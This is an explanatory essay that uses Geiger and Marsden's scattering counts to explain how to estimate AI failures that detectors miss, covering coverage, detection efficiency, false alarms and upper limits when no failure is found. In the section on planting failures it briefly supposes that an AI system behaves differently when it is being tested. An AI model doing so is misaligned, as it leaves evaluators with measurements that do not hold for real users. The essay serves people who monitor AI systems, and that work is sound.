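# Estimating Unobserved AI Failures by Counting Rare Events, as Geiger and Marsden Counted Scattered Particles

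## What did Geiger and Marsden count, and what did they infer from it?

Alpha particles are heavy, positively charged particles that radium and some other radioactive elements emit. Between 1909 and 1913, in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at the University of Manchester, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden aimed them at thin sheets of metal and counted, by eye, the few that came away at large angles. Rutherford used the counts to argue that an atom has a tiny, intensely charged centre, now called the nucleus. Many textbooks describe this work as a single experiment with a gold foil. *'Rutherford's experiment' on alpha particles scattering* (Leone, Robotti and Verna, 2018) traces that account to a loose merging of separate experiments that ran from 1906 to 1913.

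People who run AI systems face a similar counting problem. A *failure* is an occasion when the system does something its evaluators defined in advance as wrong, and a *trial* is one opportunity for a failure, such as a conversation, a task or a mile driven. A *detector* flags some of the failures. It may be a human reviewer, a classifier, a language model acting as judge or a user who complains. The rest are *hidden failures*, which went unrecorded because nobody looked or the detector missed them. Geiger and Marsden also saw only a small fraction of what happened in their apparatus, but they still estimated how many particles in ten million were scattered. Nobody has established that their reasoning transfers to AI, and how well the analogy fits depends on exactly what they counted and what they had to assume.

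### Counting by eye

An alpha particle is a helium atom without its electrons, far too small to see. When it strikes a screen coated with zinc sulphide, it usually makes a faint flash, or scintillation. The chemist William Crookes noticed the flashes in 1903 while looking for some radium he had spilled, according to *William Crookes and the Turbulent Luminous Sea*, from the American university consortium ORAU. Older tools such as photographic plates registered only the accumulated effect of many particles. Each flash on the screen came from a single particle, so an observer with a microscope could count the flashes.

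Counting scintillations was miserable work. Observers sat in the dark for a long time to let their eyes adapt, then counted for a minute or two at a stretch with long breaks in between. In a letter of July 1908, reprinted in the American Institute of Physics's *Alpha Particles and the Atom*, Rutherford called Geiger "a demon at the work of counting scintillations" who could count at intervals all night. Rutherford himself swore and gave up after two minutes.

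In 1908, Rutherford and Geiger used an electrical counter, the forerunner of the Geiger counter, to check whether counting flashes gave the right number of particles. Each particle passing through the counter set off a cascade of ions that visibly moved a needle. They used it to estimate that a gram of radium emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles per second. They then calculated how many particles should hit a zinc sulphide screen each minute and compared this with the number of flashes they saw. Baily (2012) reproduces the comparison in *Early Atomic Models*. The ratio of flashes seen to particles expected ranged from 0.80 to 1.29 across ten rows, with a stated average of 0.96, although the rows actually average nearer 0.99.

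Such a ratio estimates *detection efficiency*. For a screen, this is the share of arriving particles that are recorded as flashes. For an AI system, it is the share of failures in the examined trials that the detector flags, which statisticians also call sensitivity or recall. In Manchester, the observer's eye was as much a part of the detector as the zinc sulphide. Marsden and Barratt (1911), in *The α Particles emitted by the Active Deposits of Thorium and Actinium*, warned that untrained observers often miss faint flashes and tend to miss several in a row.

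### One in eight thousand

Early in 1909 Rutherford suggested that Marsden, a student Geiger was training, look for alpha particles coming straight back off a metal surface. Marsden later said he doubted Rutherford expected to find any.

*On a Diffuse Reflection of the α-Particles* (Geiger and Marsden, 1909) describes a conical glass tube that held radium emanation (the gas now known as radon) behind a thin mica window, with a metal plate about a centimetre from the window. A lead plate blocked the direct path from the tube to the zinc sulphide screen, so a particle could reach the screen only by turning round somewhere on the way. Geiger and Marsden counted the flashes on one particular square millimetre of the screen, then replaced the metal plate with another in the same position.

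| Metal | Atomic weight | Flashes per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 207 | 62 |
| Gold | 197 | 67 |
| Platinum | 195 | 63 |
| Tin | 119 | 34 |
| Silver | 108 | 27 |
| Copper | 64 | 14.5 |
| Iron | 56 | 10.2 |
| Aluminium | 27 | 3.4 |

Heavier metals turned back more particles, and gold turned back about twenty times as many as aluminium. Lead deviated slightly from this pattern, and Geiger and Marsden suspected impurities. As they added more gold foils, the count rose with thickness and then levelled off, so the particles were turning round inside the metal and not at its surface.

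Even with no metal plate in place, the screen showed about one flash a minute, from particles that the air had turned aside. Geiger and Marsden subtracted these flashes to get the figures in the table. Physicists call such counts *background* because they appear even when the thing being looked for is absent. Subtracting background matters more when the signal is rarer. It hardly changes the figure for gold, but the raw count for aluminium must have been about 4.4 a minute, of which more than a fifth was background.

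False alarms are the background count for a detector of AI failures. Geiger and Marsden measured their background by removing the plate and counting the flashes that remained. Evaluators can't remove the failures from a deployed system, so they need a separate set of trials known to be free of failures. The stray flashes in Manchester also came from real alpha particles that had reached the screen without reflecting off the plate, whereas a false alarm records a failure that never occurred.

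Turning the counts in the table into rates requires a *denominator*, the total number of trials, which here is the number of particles that hit the metal. Without it, sixty-seven flashes a minute from gold could be a large or a tiny share of the particles that struck it. The radon tube was unsuitable for this, partly because nobody could say accurately how many particles emerged from it. Geiger and Marsden therefore switched to a small plate carrying a deposit of radium C (an isotope of bismuth), with a platinum reflector of about one square centimetre.

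They calculated how many particles struck the platinum rather than counting them. They measured the gamma rays from the deposit to work out how much radium C it held, then multiplied by the 3.4 × 10¹⁰ particles per second from the 1908 electrical counts. They used the reflector's size and distance to calculate what share of those particles would hit it. Each step was reasonable, but an error in any of them would carry into the final fraction.

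Geiger and Marsden also had to estimate the numerator, the total number of reflected particles, because they could count only those that hit the patches of screen under the microscope. They assumed that the particles spread evenly over a half sphere centred on the reflector. A half sphere of radius r has an area of 2πr². At an illustrative radius of one centimetre, that is about 628 square millimetres, so each flash on a single square millimetre would stand for about 628 reflected particles. The share of the half sphere they observed is the *coverage*, which for an AI system means the share of all trials that the detector examines.

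Three determinations gave about 1 particle in 8,000 coming back from platinum.

The 1-in-8,000 figure is best taken as an order of magnitude, because it assumes that the scattered particles spread evenly. In this arrangement the count did not change appreciably from one angle to another, but the particles struck the reflector at widely differing angles, which would blur any variation. The 1909 paper also reports a low-pressure test in which particles struck the metal at a grazing angle, and far more of them left close to the surface than the figure would give. Two years later, Rutherford noted that the figure rested on uniform scattering and an observation near 90 degrees, and he thought the experiment poorly suited to accurate calculation.

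A company with complete logs of its AI system has two advantages over Geiger and Marsden. It can count its trials directly, and it can review a random sample of conversations, which represents the rest without any assumption about how failures are distributed. A researcher outside the company, who has neither the logs nor the total number of trials, is in roughly the same position as Geiger and Marsden in 1909.

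### Rutherford's formula

The fraction alone did not lead anyone to the nucleus. Rutherford quoted the 1 in 8,000 in a lecture at Clark University in September 1909 and spoke of a particle's "encounters" with the molecules of the metal. ChemTeam's *Rutherford's Experiment*, a chronology for chemistry students, takes the plural as a sign that he was still thinking of many small deflections adding up.

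J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, pictured the atom as a sphere of evenly spread positive charge with electrons inside it. The electric force in such a sphere is never strong enough to turn an alpha particle around, so a large deflection would have to build up over many atoms. Small deflections in random directions mostly cancel, so after m encounters the average total deflection, θ, is only √m times the average single deflection. The chance that the total exceeds some angle φ falls off as e^(−φ²/θ²). Geiger had measured a gold foil in which about half the particles turned through 2 degrees or more. In Thomson's model, the chance of a deflection greater than 90 degrees in that foil would be smaller than e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

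About 1 particle in 20,000 turned through an average of 90 degrees in gold only 0.00004 centimetres thick. Rutherford (1911), in *The Scattering of α and β Particles by Matter*, concluded that each large deflection came from a single close encounter with one atom. His argument rests partly on probability. If the chance of one large deflection in a foil is 1 in 1,000, the chance of two in succession is 1 in a million, so in a thin foil almost every particle that turns sharply does so in a single encounter.

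For one atom to do this, its charge has to sit in a very small space. Rutherford put a charge Ne at the centre, where e is the elementary charge and N the number of such charges. An alpha particle flying straight at the centre would stop and turn back at a distance

b = 2NeE / (mu²)

in which E, m and u are the particle's own charge, mass and speed. With N at 100 and a fast alpha particle, b comes to 3.4 × 10⁻¹² centimetres, about three thousand times less than the radius of the atom. Most particles miss the centre by far more than that. If p is the distance by which a particle would miss the centre on a straight course, its angle of deflection φ follows from cot(φ/2) = 2p/b. At p = 10b the particle turns by less than 6 degrees. It has to come in at half of b to turn by 90.

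One can check the size of the effect with Rutherford's numbers for gold. A particle turns through at least 90 degrees if it is heading for a disc of radius b/2 around the centre of any atom. In a foil 0.00004 centimetres thick, these discs together cover about 1 part in 45,000 of the area. That is within a factor of about two of the measured 1 in 20,000, which is fair agreement given how rough the experiment was.

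Rutherford's formula for the number of flashes at each angle is

y = Q n t b² / (16 r² sin⁴(φ/2))

Here y is the number of deflected particles that land on a unit area of the screen, and Q is the number that strike the foil. The metal foil has thickness t and contains n atoms per unit volume, and its distance from the screen is r. The angle φ and the distance b are as before. Since b depends on N and u, the count should grow as the square of the central charge and fall as the fourth power of the particle's speed.

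The idea was persuasive not only because of the odds but also because about the same charge fit different data. The particles that came back from platinum implied a central charge of about 100 units. Geiger's separate measurements of small deflections in gold, which has nearly the same atomic weight, gave 97 and 114. Rutherford left open whether the charge was positive or negative, because the deflections would be the same either way.

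### The tests of 1913

Geiger and Marsden (1913) tested the formula term by term, counting more than 100,000 flashes in the process. To vary the angle, they kept the source and foil fixed and turned the evacuated metal box around them, which carried the screen and microscope with it. They covered deflections from 5 to 150 degrees but could not observe larger ones because the lead shielding around the source got in the way.

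Over that range the number of particles varied from 1 to 250,000, but Geiger and Marsden reported that they could count with certainty only between about 5 and 90 flashes a minute. They therefore started with a fresh, strong source at the large angles, where flashes were scarce. As the radon decayed over the following days, they moved to smaller and smaller angles to keep the flashes at a countable rate, and used the known rate of decay to put all the results on one scale. For smaller angles they also narrowed the beam, and took comparison counts whenever they changed the opening.

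The table below gives one set of counts that Geiger and Marsden made with a silver foil, 51 hours after they filled the tube. The counts are in flashes per minute, and N in this table means the corrected count, not the central charge.

| Angle φ | Without foil | With foil | Difference | Corrected for decay, N | N × sin⁴(φ/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150° | 0.2 | 4.95 | 4.75 | 6.95 | 6.0 |
| 135° | 2.6 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 8.35 | 6.1 |
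| 120° | 3.8 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| 105° | 0.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| 75° | 0.0 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 41.9 | 5.8 |
| 60° | 0.3 | 69.2 | 68.9 | 101 | 6.3 |

In the row for 135 degrees, they counted 8.3 flashes a minute with the silver in place and 2.6 without it. Those 2.6 came from particles that had bounced off the walls of the box and the edge of the opening that shaped the beam. Subtracting them leaves 5.7. By then the source had fallen to 0.683 of its original strength, so they divided 5.7 by 0.683 and got 8.35, the count a fresh source would have given. Under Rutherford's formula, the count is proportional to 1/sin⁴(φ/2), which is 1.38 at 135 degrees, and 8.35 divided by 1.38 is 6.1.

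If the formula is right, the last column should hold the same number all the way down. It stays between 5.3 and 6.3 while the corrected count rises more than fourteenfold. The lowest value belongs to the row with the heaviest background, over a third of the raw count, though one row in a set this small proves nothing about the cause. (How much scatter to expect from chance alone is a matter for the statistics of small counts.)

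The fit was less close over the full range. In the collected results for silver, the quantity that should have stayed constant rose from 19.3 at 150 degrees to 30.6 at 15 degrees. Geiger and Marsden admitted that the drift was systematic and attributed it to slight asymmetries in the apparatus and similar causes. This rise of nearly 60 percent was small compared with the rise in the count itself, which was almost five thousandfold over the same angles. No rival account of the atom fit the counts nearly as well.

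The other tests had the same form. With one to nine layers of gold foil, the count rose roughly in proportion to the thickness. For metals from gold to aluminium, and for carbon in paraffin wax, scattering per atom was approximately proportional to the square of the atomic weight. When they slowed the particles with sheets of mica, the count rose tenfold, roughly in proportion to the inverse fourth power of the speed, as Rutherford's formula required.

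Background flashes nearly ruined some of these measurements. In one trial of the thickness apparatus, the screen showed 60 flashes a minute with no foil in place. Geiger and Marsden added a small movable shield that cut this background to half a flash a minute, and then counted 14 a minute from an aluminium foil. Removing a background is better than subtracting it, where possible, because subtracting 60 from 74 every time would have left a very uncertain 14.

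All of these tests measured only relative changes between counts from the same kind of screen. If a screen flashes for a fixed share of the particles that hit it, every count is too low by the same factor, which cancels when the counts are compared. The comparison fails if that share varies. Slow particles made fainter flashes, and Geiger and Marsden stopped the speed test at about the point where the flashes became hard to see.

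Comparisons between two versions of an AI system depend on the same condition. If one detector checks both versions and catches the same share of failures in each, the ratio of the two counts estimates the ratio of actual failures, even if the share is unknown. But unlike alpha particles of one speed, failures differ from one another, so a new version may fail in ways that the detector is worse at catching. Its count would then drop even though the system had not improved.

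### The one absolute number

Geiger and Marsden could not determine the size of the central charge from ratios. They needed the actual fraction of the beam that arrived at a given angle, so the particles they missed now mattered.

The fraction of particles deflected was so small that they had to measure the deflected particles and the beam by different methods. They counted the deflected particles as flashes and corrected for the roughly 15 percent that produced no flash on the screens they were using. In 1908 the flashes had agreed with the electrical count to within a few percent, but detection efficiency can differ from screen to screen. In one case they measured the beam by leaving a radon tube for several weeks, until its direct beam was weak enough to count by eye. In other experiments they estimated the beam from gamma rays and geometry, much as in 1909. The missed 15 percent matters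 most in the gamma-ray experiments. When they counted both the beam and the deflected particles on the same screen, they missed the same share of each, so the ratio was unaffected.

Geiger and Marsden found that a gold foil 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ centimetres thick scattered 3.7 in 10 million of radium C's alpha particles through 45 degrees onto one square millimetre of screen, one centimetre away. From this fraction, Rutherford's formula gives a b of about 3.2 × 10⁻¹² centimetres and a central charge of about 96 units, close to half of gold's atomic weight of 197. They thought this was probably right to within 20 percent. Gold's nucleus actually carries 79 units, a fifth less than half the atomic weight, so the true value is at the edge of their margin.

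Geiger and Marsden had a larger uncertainty than the screen correction. The count depends on the square of the central charge, so a small percentage error in the count causes about half that error in the charge. If they had not corrected for the missing 15 percent, their value for the charge would have been about 8 percent lower, which is well within the error they allowed for and happens to be slightly closer to the true value.

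The case for the nucleus rested on how Geiger and Marsden's counts changed with angle, metal and particle speed. Estimating the events they had missed was one step in making that case, which would have stood even if the screens had caught only a third of the particles, as long as the fraction was the same everywhere. An estimate of hidden AI failures depends more on the detection rate, because the corrected count is itself the answer. If a detector catches half the failures, the total will be wrong by a factor of two until someone measures that fraction. Evaluators also lack a formula like Rutherford's, which gave Geiger and Marsden the expected count at each angle before they began counting.

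## How does a count become an estimate of the failures nobody saw?

Geiger and Marsden corrected their counts for particles scattered in directions they were not watching and for particles that made no flash. A count of AI failures needs both corrections, because some conversations are never examined and the detector misses some failures in the others.

Suppose an AI system holds 2,000,000 conversations in a month. A detector examines a random half of them, and people read what it flags and confirm 40 failures. The evaluators also test the detector on 50 *planted failures*, which are failures they already know about, and it catches 20. Coverage is therefore 0.5, and detection efficiency is 20/50, or 0.4. This example assumes that 0.4 is accurate, though getting a trustworthy value for the efficiency is a separate problem.

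### From 40 failures to 200

Suppose every conversation has the same tiny chance of containing a failure, and a failure in one conversation has no bearing on any other. The number of failures in a month then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. If a month like this one produces λ failures on average, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

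where e is the base of natural logarithms. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the count itself gives a rough idea of its own error.

The detector records a failure only if it examines the conversation and then flags the failure. The probability of both, p, is coverage times efficiency, or 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Sutton (2009), in *Upper Limits from Counting Experiments with Multiple Pipelines*, considers a similar setting, the search for bursts of gravitational waves. Sutton divides the observing time into a very large number of short intervals, each with a very small chance of a recorded event, and shows that the recorded count also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean pλ + b, where b is the expected background. For the AI system, conversations can take the place of the intervals.

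Since people confirmed all 40 failures, b is zero. Setting the count n equal to its expected value and solving for λ gives

estimated failures = n / (coverage × efficiency) = 40 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 200

Of these 200 failures, 160 are hidden, for two different reasons:

| | In examined conversations | In unexamined conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Hidden | 60 | 100 | 160 |
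| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A better detector would find some of the 60 but none of the 100, unless it also examined more conversations.

Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2018), in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, review ways to count populations that nobody can list, such as the people who inject drugs in a city. If the probability of recording each member is known, they note, dividing the count by it gives an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average over many repetitions. If the probability has to be estimated from the counts themselves, the estimate of the population can be unstable or even negative. We would expect 40 recorded failures from 200 failures with a 20 percent chance of being recorded, but also from 80 with a 50 percent chance or 4,000 with a 1 percent chance, so we can't infer the total from the count alone.

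Most companies would probably sample their traffic unevenly. A team might examine every conversation that drew a complaint and one in ten of the others. It can still estimate the total by weighting each confirmed failure by one divided by its chance of being recorded. If the team detects 40% of the failures in the conversations it examines, an efficiency of 0.4, a failure from the complaints counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5 failures, and a failure from the other conversations counts as 1/(0.1 × 0.4), or 25. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It allows any mixture of sampling rates as long as the team knows them and none is zero.

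### How far off could the 200 be?

Chance affects two numbers in the estimate, the 40 confirmed failures and the 20 planted failures that the detector caught. The standard deviation of a Poisson count of 40 is about √40, or 6.3, which is 16 percent of the count. The standard error of the efficiency is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 0.069, which is 17 percent of 0.4. The coverage adds no further error, because the company knows how many conversations it examined.

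The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

√(0.158² + 0.173²) = 0.235

That is 23.5 percent of 200, so the estimate is roughly 200 ± 47.

The ± 47 is one standard deviation, but the uncertainty extends further above the estimate than below it, because the estimate comes from dividing by a small, uncertain number. Working with the logarithm of the estimate, which suits a ratio better, gives a 95 percent range from about 126 to 317. The data therefore clearly rule out a total of 40 failures but are consistent with either 150 or 300.

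The calculation also helps a team decide where to spend effort. In this example, planting 450 more failures would reduce the error on the total more than examining another million conversations. If the detector examined the other million conversations too, it would find about 80 failures in all, and the error would fall from 47 to about 41. If the evaluators instead planted 500 failures and the detector caught 200 of them, the error would fall to about 33.

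### What happened and what tends to happen

The figure of 200 is an estimate of both how many failures occurred last month and how many occur on average in a month like it. These two numbers differ only by chance. A system that averages 200 failures a month will have 185 in some months and 215 in others, even if its quality doesn't change.

*Assessing the impacts of time to detection distribution assumptions* (2016), a paper on bird surveys, uses the fact that under the Poisson model, recorded and unrecorded events are independent Poisson counts with means λp and λ(1 − p) (40 and 160 in the AI example). An unusually high number of recorded failures in one month therefore does not imply that there were unusually many hidden ones too. The recorded count helps estimate the hidden failures only because it helps estimate λ.

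If the efficiency were exactly 0.4, the error would be about 28 for the number of failures that occurred and about 32 for the long-run monthly average. Including the uncertainty in the efficiency raises these errors to 45 and 47, so the distinction hardly matters in this example, but it matters more as detection improves. If a perfect detector examined every conversation and found 200 failures, the company would know exactly how many had occurred, but the long-run monthly average would still be uncertain by √200, or about 14.

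A company needs the number of failures that occurred to know how many users a fault harmed. It needs the underlying rate, here about 100 failures per million conversations, to forecast next month's failures or compare two versions of the system.

### Counting flags that nobody has checked

Human confirmation takes time, and evaluators often go without it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write that evaluators commonly report the raw share of answers that a language-model judge marks correct. When failures are rare, this can give a badly wrong estimate of how often they occur.

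A detector's *specificity* is the share of the failure-free trials it examines that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the detector in the example has a specificity of 0.999, so it raises a false alarm on one clean conversation in a thousand. Nearly all of the million conversations it examined were clean, so they produce about 1,000 false alarms. Adding the 40 real catches gives about 1,040 flags, of which about one in 26 is real. Someone who counted every flag as a failure and divided by 0.2 would estimate about 5,200 failures instead of 200.

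*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators in use at MagicSchool, an educational AI company. It reports that when real failures become rare, even a 1 percent false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than there are real failures and overwhelms the analysts. At that rate, the detector in the example would raise about 10,000 false alarms along with its 40 catches. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for fabricated citations. With 2 percent of citations fabricated, which is two hundred times the failure rate in the example, the best tools found one real case for every 6 to 10 flags, and the most aggressive found fewer than one in 35.

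When failures are rare, specificity matters more than detection efficiency. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a violation that affects 0.1 percent of content. A labeller that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent items would overstate the rate by about 90 percent. Missed violations shrink the measured rate by the same proportion whatever the true rate is, but false alarms add a nearly fixed amount, which is larger relative to the true rate when violations are rarer.

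Medical researchers have had the same trouble with screening tests. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that now carries their names. The share of trials that a detector flags is

f = d r + (1 − s)(1 − r)

where

- f is the share of examined trials that the detector flags,
- r is the share of examined trials that really contain a failure,
- d is the detection efficiency,
- s is the specificity, so 1 − s is the false-alarm rate.

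The term d r is the real catches and the other term is the false alarms. Solving for r gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

r = (f + s − 1) / (d + s − 1)

The estimated failure rate is the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the efficiency minus the false-alarm rate. Geiger and Marsden subtracted their background flashes in much the same way. The denominator is slightly smaller than the efficiency because a trial that contains a failure cannot also produce a false alarm. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this formula for the failure rates of language models.

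With 1,040 flags per million, an efficiency of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.999, the formula gives (0.00104 − 0.001) / 0.399, or about 100 failures per million. This agrees with the confirmed count, and it looks as though the company could have skipped the human readers. But the result depends heavily on the third and fourth decimal places of the specificity:

| Specificity | False alarms expected per million | Estimated failures per million |
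|---|---|---|
| 0.9991 | 900 | 351 |
| 0.9990 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.9989 | 1,100 | −150 |

A change of one part in ten thousand is enough to turn 100 failures per million into a negative number.

Correct algebra can still give a negative rate, which is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that this happens when no true rate could have produced the observed flag rate with the chosen efficiency and specificity. In the bottom row, false alarms alone should have produced 1,100 flags, but the detector raised only 1,040. Either the specificity is wrong or chance produced fewer flags than expected. Some researchers replace any negative estimate with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. This is a poor choice for a safety report, because readers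 may take zero as a finding that the system never fails.

Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test caught 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The specificity depends on a single false positive among 32 people, and a second would have made the corrected prevalence negative.

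*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of language models that recommend films and products, ran into the same problem. For the film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The audit kept the raw rates as its main result.

### The error of the corrected rate

Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to language-model judges and also give its approximate variance. In the notation used here it is

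Var(r) = [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + r² d(1 − d)/m₁ ] / (d + s − 1)²

where n is the number of examined trials, m₀ the number of known clean trials used to measure specificity, and m₁ the number of known failures used to measure efficiency. The terms inside the square brackets cover chance variation in the flags, in the measured specificity and in the measured efficiency. When failures are rare, r² is minute and (1 − r)² is almost 1, so a mistake about specificity comes through at nearly full strength.

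In the example, n is a million and m₁ is 50. Suppose the evaluators measured the specificity on 10,000 clean conversations. The estimate is 100 failures per million, with errors of about 17 from the efficiency, 81 from the flags and 790 from the specificity. Reducing the specificity error to 25 would take about ten million conversations known to be clean, five times the system's monthly traffic.

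Even if the specificity were known exactly, the uncertainty would still be about ± 83 failures per million, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from month to month. Confirmation by people gives an estimate of 100 ± 23 per million. It takes 1,040 readings, which is little work for that much less uncertainty.

The correction works much better for common outcomes. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 marks 30 percent of answers correct. About 200 human-labelled answers are enough to narrow the 95 percent interval for the true accuracy to less than ten percentage points.

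The estimate also becomes less certain as the denominator, called Youden's J, gets closer to zero. J is zero for a detector that flags clean trials as often as failures. Fiedler (2026) stresses in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance grows as 1/J², so halving J doubles the standard error. J is 0.399 in the example, and a weak judge with a J of 0.1 would make the standard error about four times as large.

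Simulation can also give the uncertainty, without a variance formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of points from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. On pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (its specificity). The paper then redrew the sample of papers, the sensitivity and the specificity at random 10,000 times, applied the Rogan-Gladen formula each time, and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the uncertainty range.

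A platform that samples unevenly and also has fallible reviewers can combine the two corrections. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, corrects each reviewer's label for false alarms and misses, then divides it by the item's chance of selection. In Leipus's simulated marketplaces, the label correction contributed more to the variance than the sampling did, at every prevalence tried. The error rates were invented, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

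### When the count is zero

Suppose the detector had examined its million conversations and people had confirmed no failures. The formula would give 0/0.2, or zero failures, with an apparent error of zero. That error is not believable, because a system with a low but nonzero failure rate will often go a month without a recorded failure.

An upper limit is more useful. If the expected number of recorded failures is m, the Poisson probability of recording none is e^(−m). This is 5 percent when m is 3.0 and less when m is larger. For a perfect detector, zero failures in n trials therefore gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reporting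 series of operations with no deaths or no complications.

For smaller samples, the limit can be calculated exactly. If n trials produce no failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of r at which (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this to rules for letting AI agents act without human approval. After ten approvals without a problem, the upper limit is still 25.9 percent. The best guess is lower. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure on the eleventh attempt would be 1 in 12. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) starts from a target error rate and finds that showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error.

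All of these figures assume that someone would have noticed a failure. An imperfect detector raises the limit, because the 3.0 applies to recorded failures and the actual number is larger. At an efficiency of 0.4, no confirmed failures in a million examined conversations gives

3.0 / 0.4 = 7.5 failures per million

as the 95 percent upper limit. Across all 2,000,000 conversations, that is an average of up to 15 failures a month. The 2,995 error-free documents would likewise become about 7,500 if the checkers caught only 40 percent of errors.

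The efficiency is also uncertain, which raises the limit further. Twenty catches out of 50 are compatible with a true efficiency as low as about 0.28, which would put the limit at 10.7 per million. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* covers the equivalent problem in physics, where an experiment records no events and the strength of the particle beam is uncertain by 5 percent. The upper limit on the rate is considerably higher than it would be if the beam strength were known exactly.

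If nobody has measured the efficiency, an empty record sets no upper limit on the failure rate. At an efficiency of 0.01 it would allow 300 failures per million, at 0.001 it would allow 3,000, and the record rules out neither. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore tells medical reviewers who find no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the original researchers looked for them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check that missed defects in an ordering agent. The check failed none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them.

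Finding no confirmed failures is also different from getting no flags. A detector with a specificity of 0.999 should raise about a thousand false alarms in a million clean conversations. If it raises none, the most likely explanation is that someone has disconnected it or changed its settings.

### What the model assumes

The failure rate does not have to stay constant through the month. If failures are more common on some days than on others, the total still follows a Poisson distribution, as long as they remain independent of one another. The estimate of 200 ± 47 does depend on several other conditions:

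- Failures occur independently. If one bad software update caused 30 of the 40, the √40 in the calculation would badly understate the error.
- The examined half is a random half, or the team knows each conversation's chance of selection. If the detector got the more suspicious half, the unexamined half would hold fewer than 100 failures and the estimate would be too high.
- The people who confirm the flags are right. If they wrongly accepted 1 percent of the 1,000 false alarms, they would add ten failures to the count, and the estimate would rise from 200 to 250.
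- Everyone uses the same definition of a failure, for the planted ones as well as the confirmed ones, and the record counts each failure once.
- The efficiency measured in the test also holds for the live system. Fiedler gives a warning example from biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The same judge, Mistral Large, had a J of about 0.09 when it graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's.
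- The planted failures have the same mix of easy and hard cases as the real ones. Not every failure needs the same chance of detection. A detector that catches 80 percent of one kind and none of another has an average efficiency of 0.4 if the two kinds are equally common. But if the kind it never catches makes up three-quarters of the real failures, the average is 0.2, and the 40 confirmed failures stand for 400.

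## How can the share of failures a detector catches be measured?

The estimate of 200 failures used a detection efficiency of 0.4, based on a test in which the detector caught 20 of 50 planted failures. Efficiency is hard to measure because it is a share of all failures, including those nobody has found. Evaluators can plant failures, have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, or weight that sample toward conversations the detector nearly flagged. These methods rest on different assumptions, and some cost far more than others.

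### Planting known failures

Planting failures is the same kind of test as Rutherford and Geiger's 1908 check of the zinc sulphide screen. If the detector's true efficiency is 0.4, planting about 150 failures reduces the standard error to 10 percent of the estimate, and planting 600 reduces it to 5 percent. This design usually takes the least work, because nobody has to search for failures.

The hard part is choosing which failures to plant. Evaluators who write their own examples may make them too obvious. Past failures from the company's records are more realistic, but if the same detector found them, it will probably catch them again and its efficiency will look close to 1. Failures that users reported avoid this problem, but users mostly report what they can see. If the detector catches 80 percent of the planted failures but only 40 percent of the real ones, the estimated total will be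 half the true number.

Evaluators can also provoke failures with prompts designed to make the AI system go wrong. If the system behaves differently when tested, these failures may be cruder or subtler than those real users encounter, and the measured efficiency would apply only to the test. Adding copies of recorded conversations to the detector's queue avoids this problem, because the system responded before the test began.

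When the detector is a person, planting failures can change the share of failures that person catches. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where a crowd of workers labels medical images. The workers had to pick out blasts, a type of cancerous blood cell. Blasts always made up 20 percent of the unlabelled images. The workers also saw images with known answers, mixed in to give them feedback, and blasts made up either 20 or 50 percent of those. Workers who got the 50 percent mix missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images.

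A reviewer will probably catch a larger share of failures in a test batch where half the conversations are failures than in ordinary work, where failures are rare. One remedy is to keep planting failures in the ordinary work, so that reviewers are tested under the conditions they work in. A classifier that scores each conversation separately doesn't have this problem.

### Reading what the detector passed

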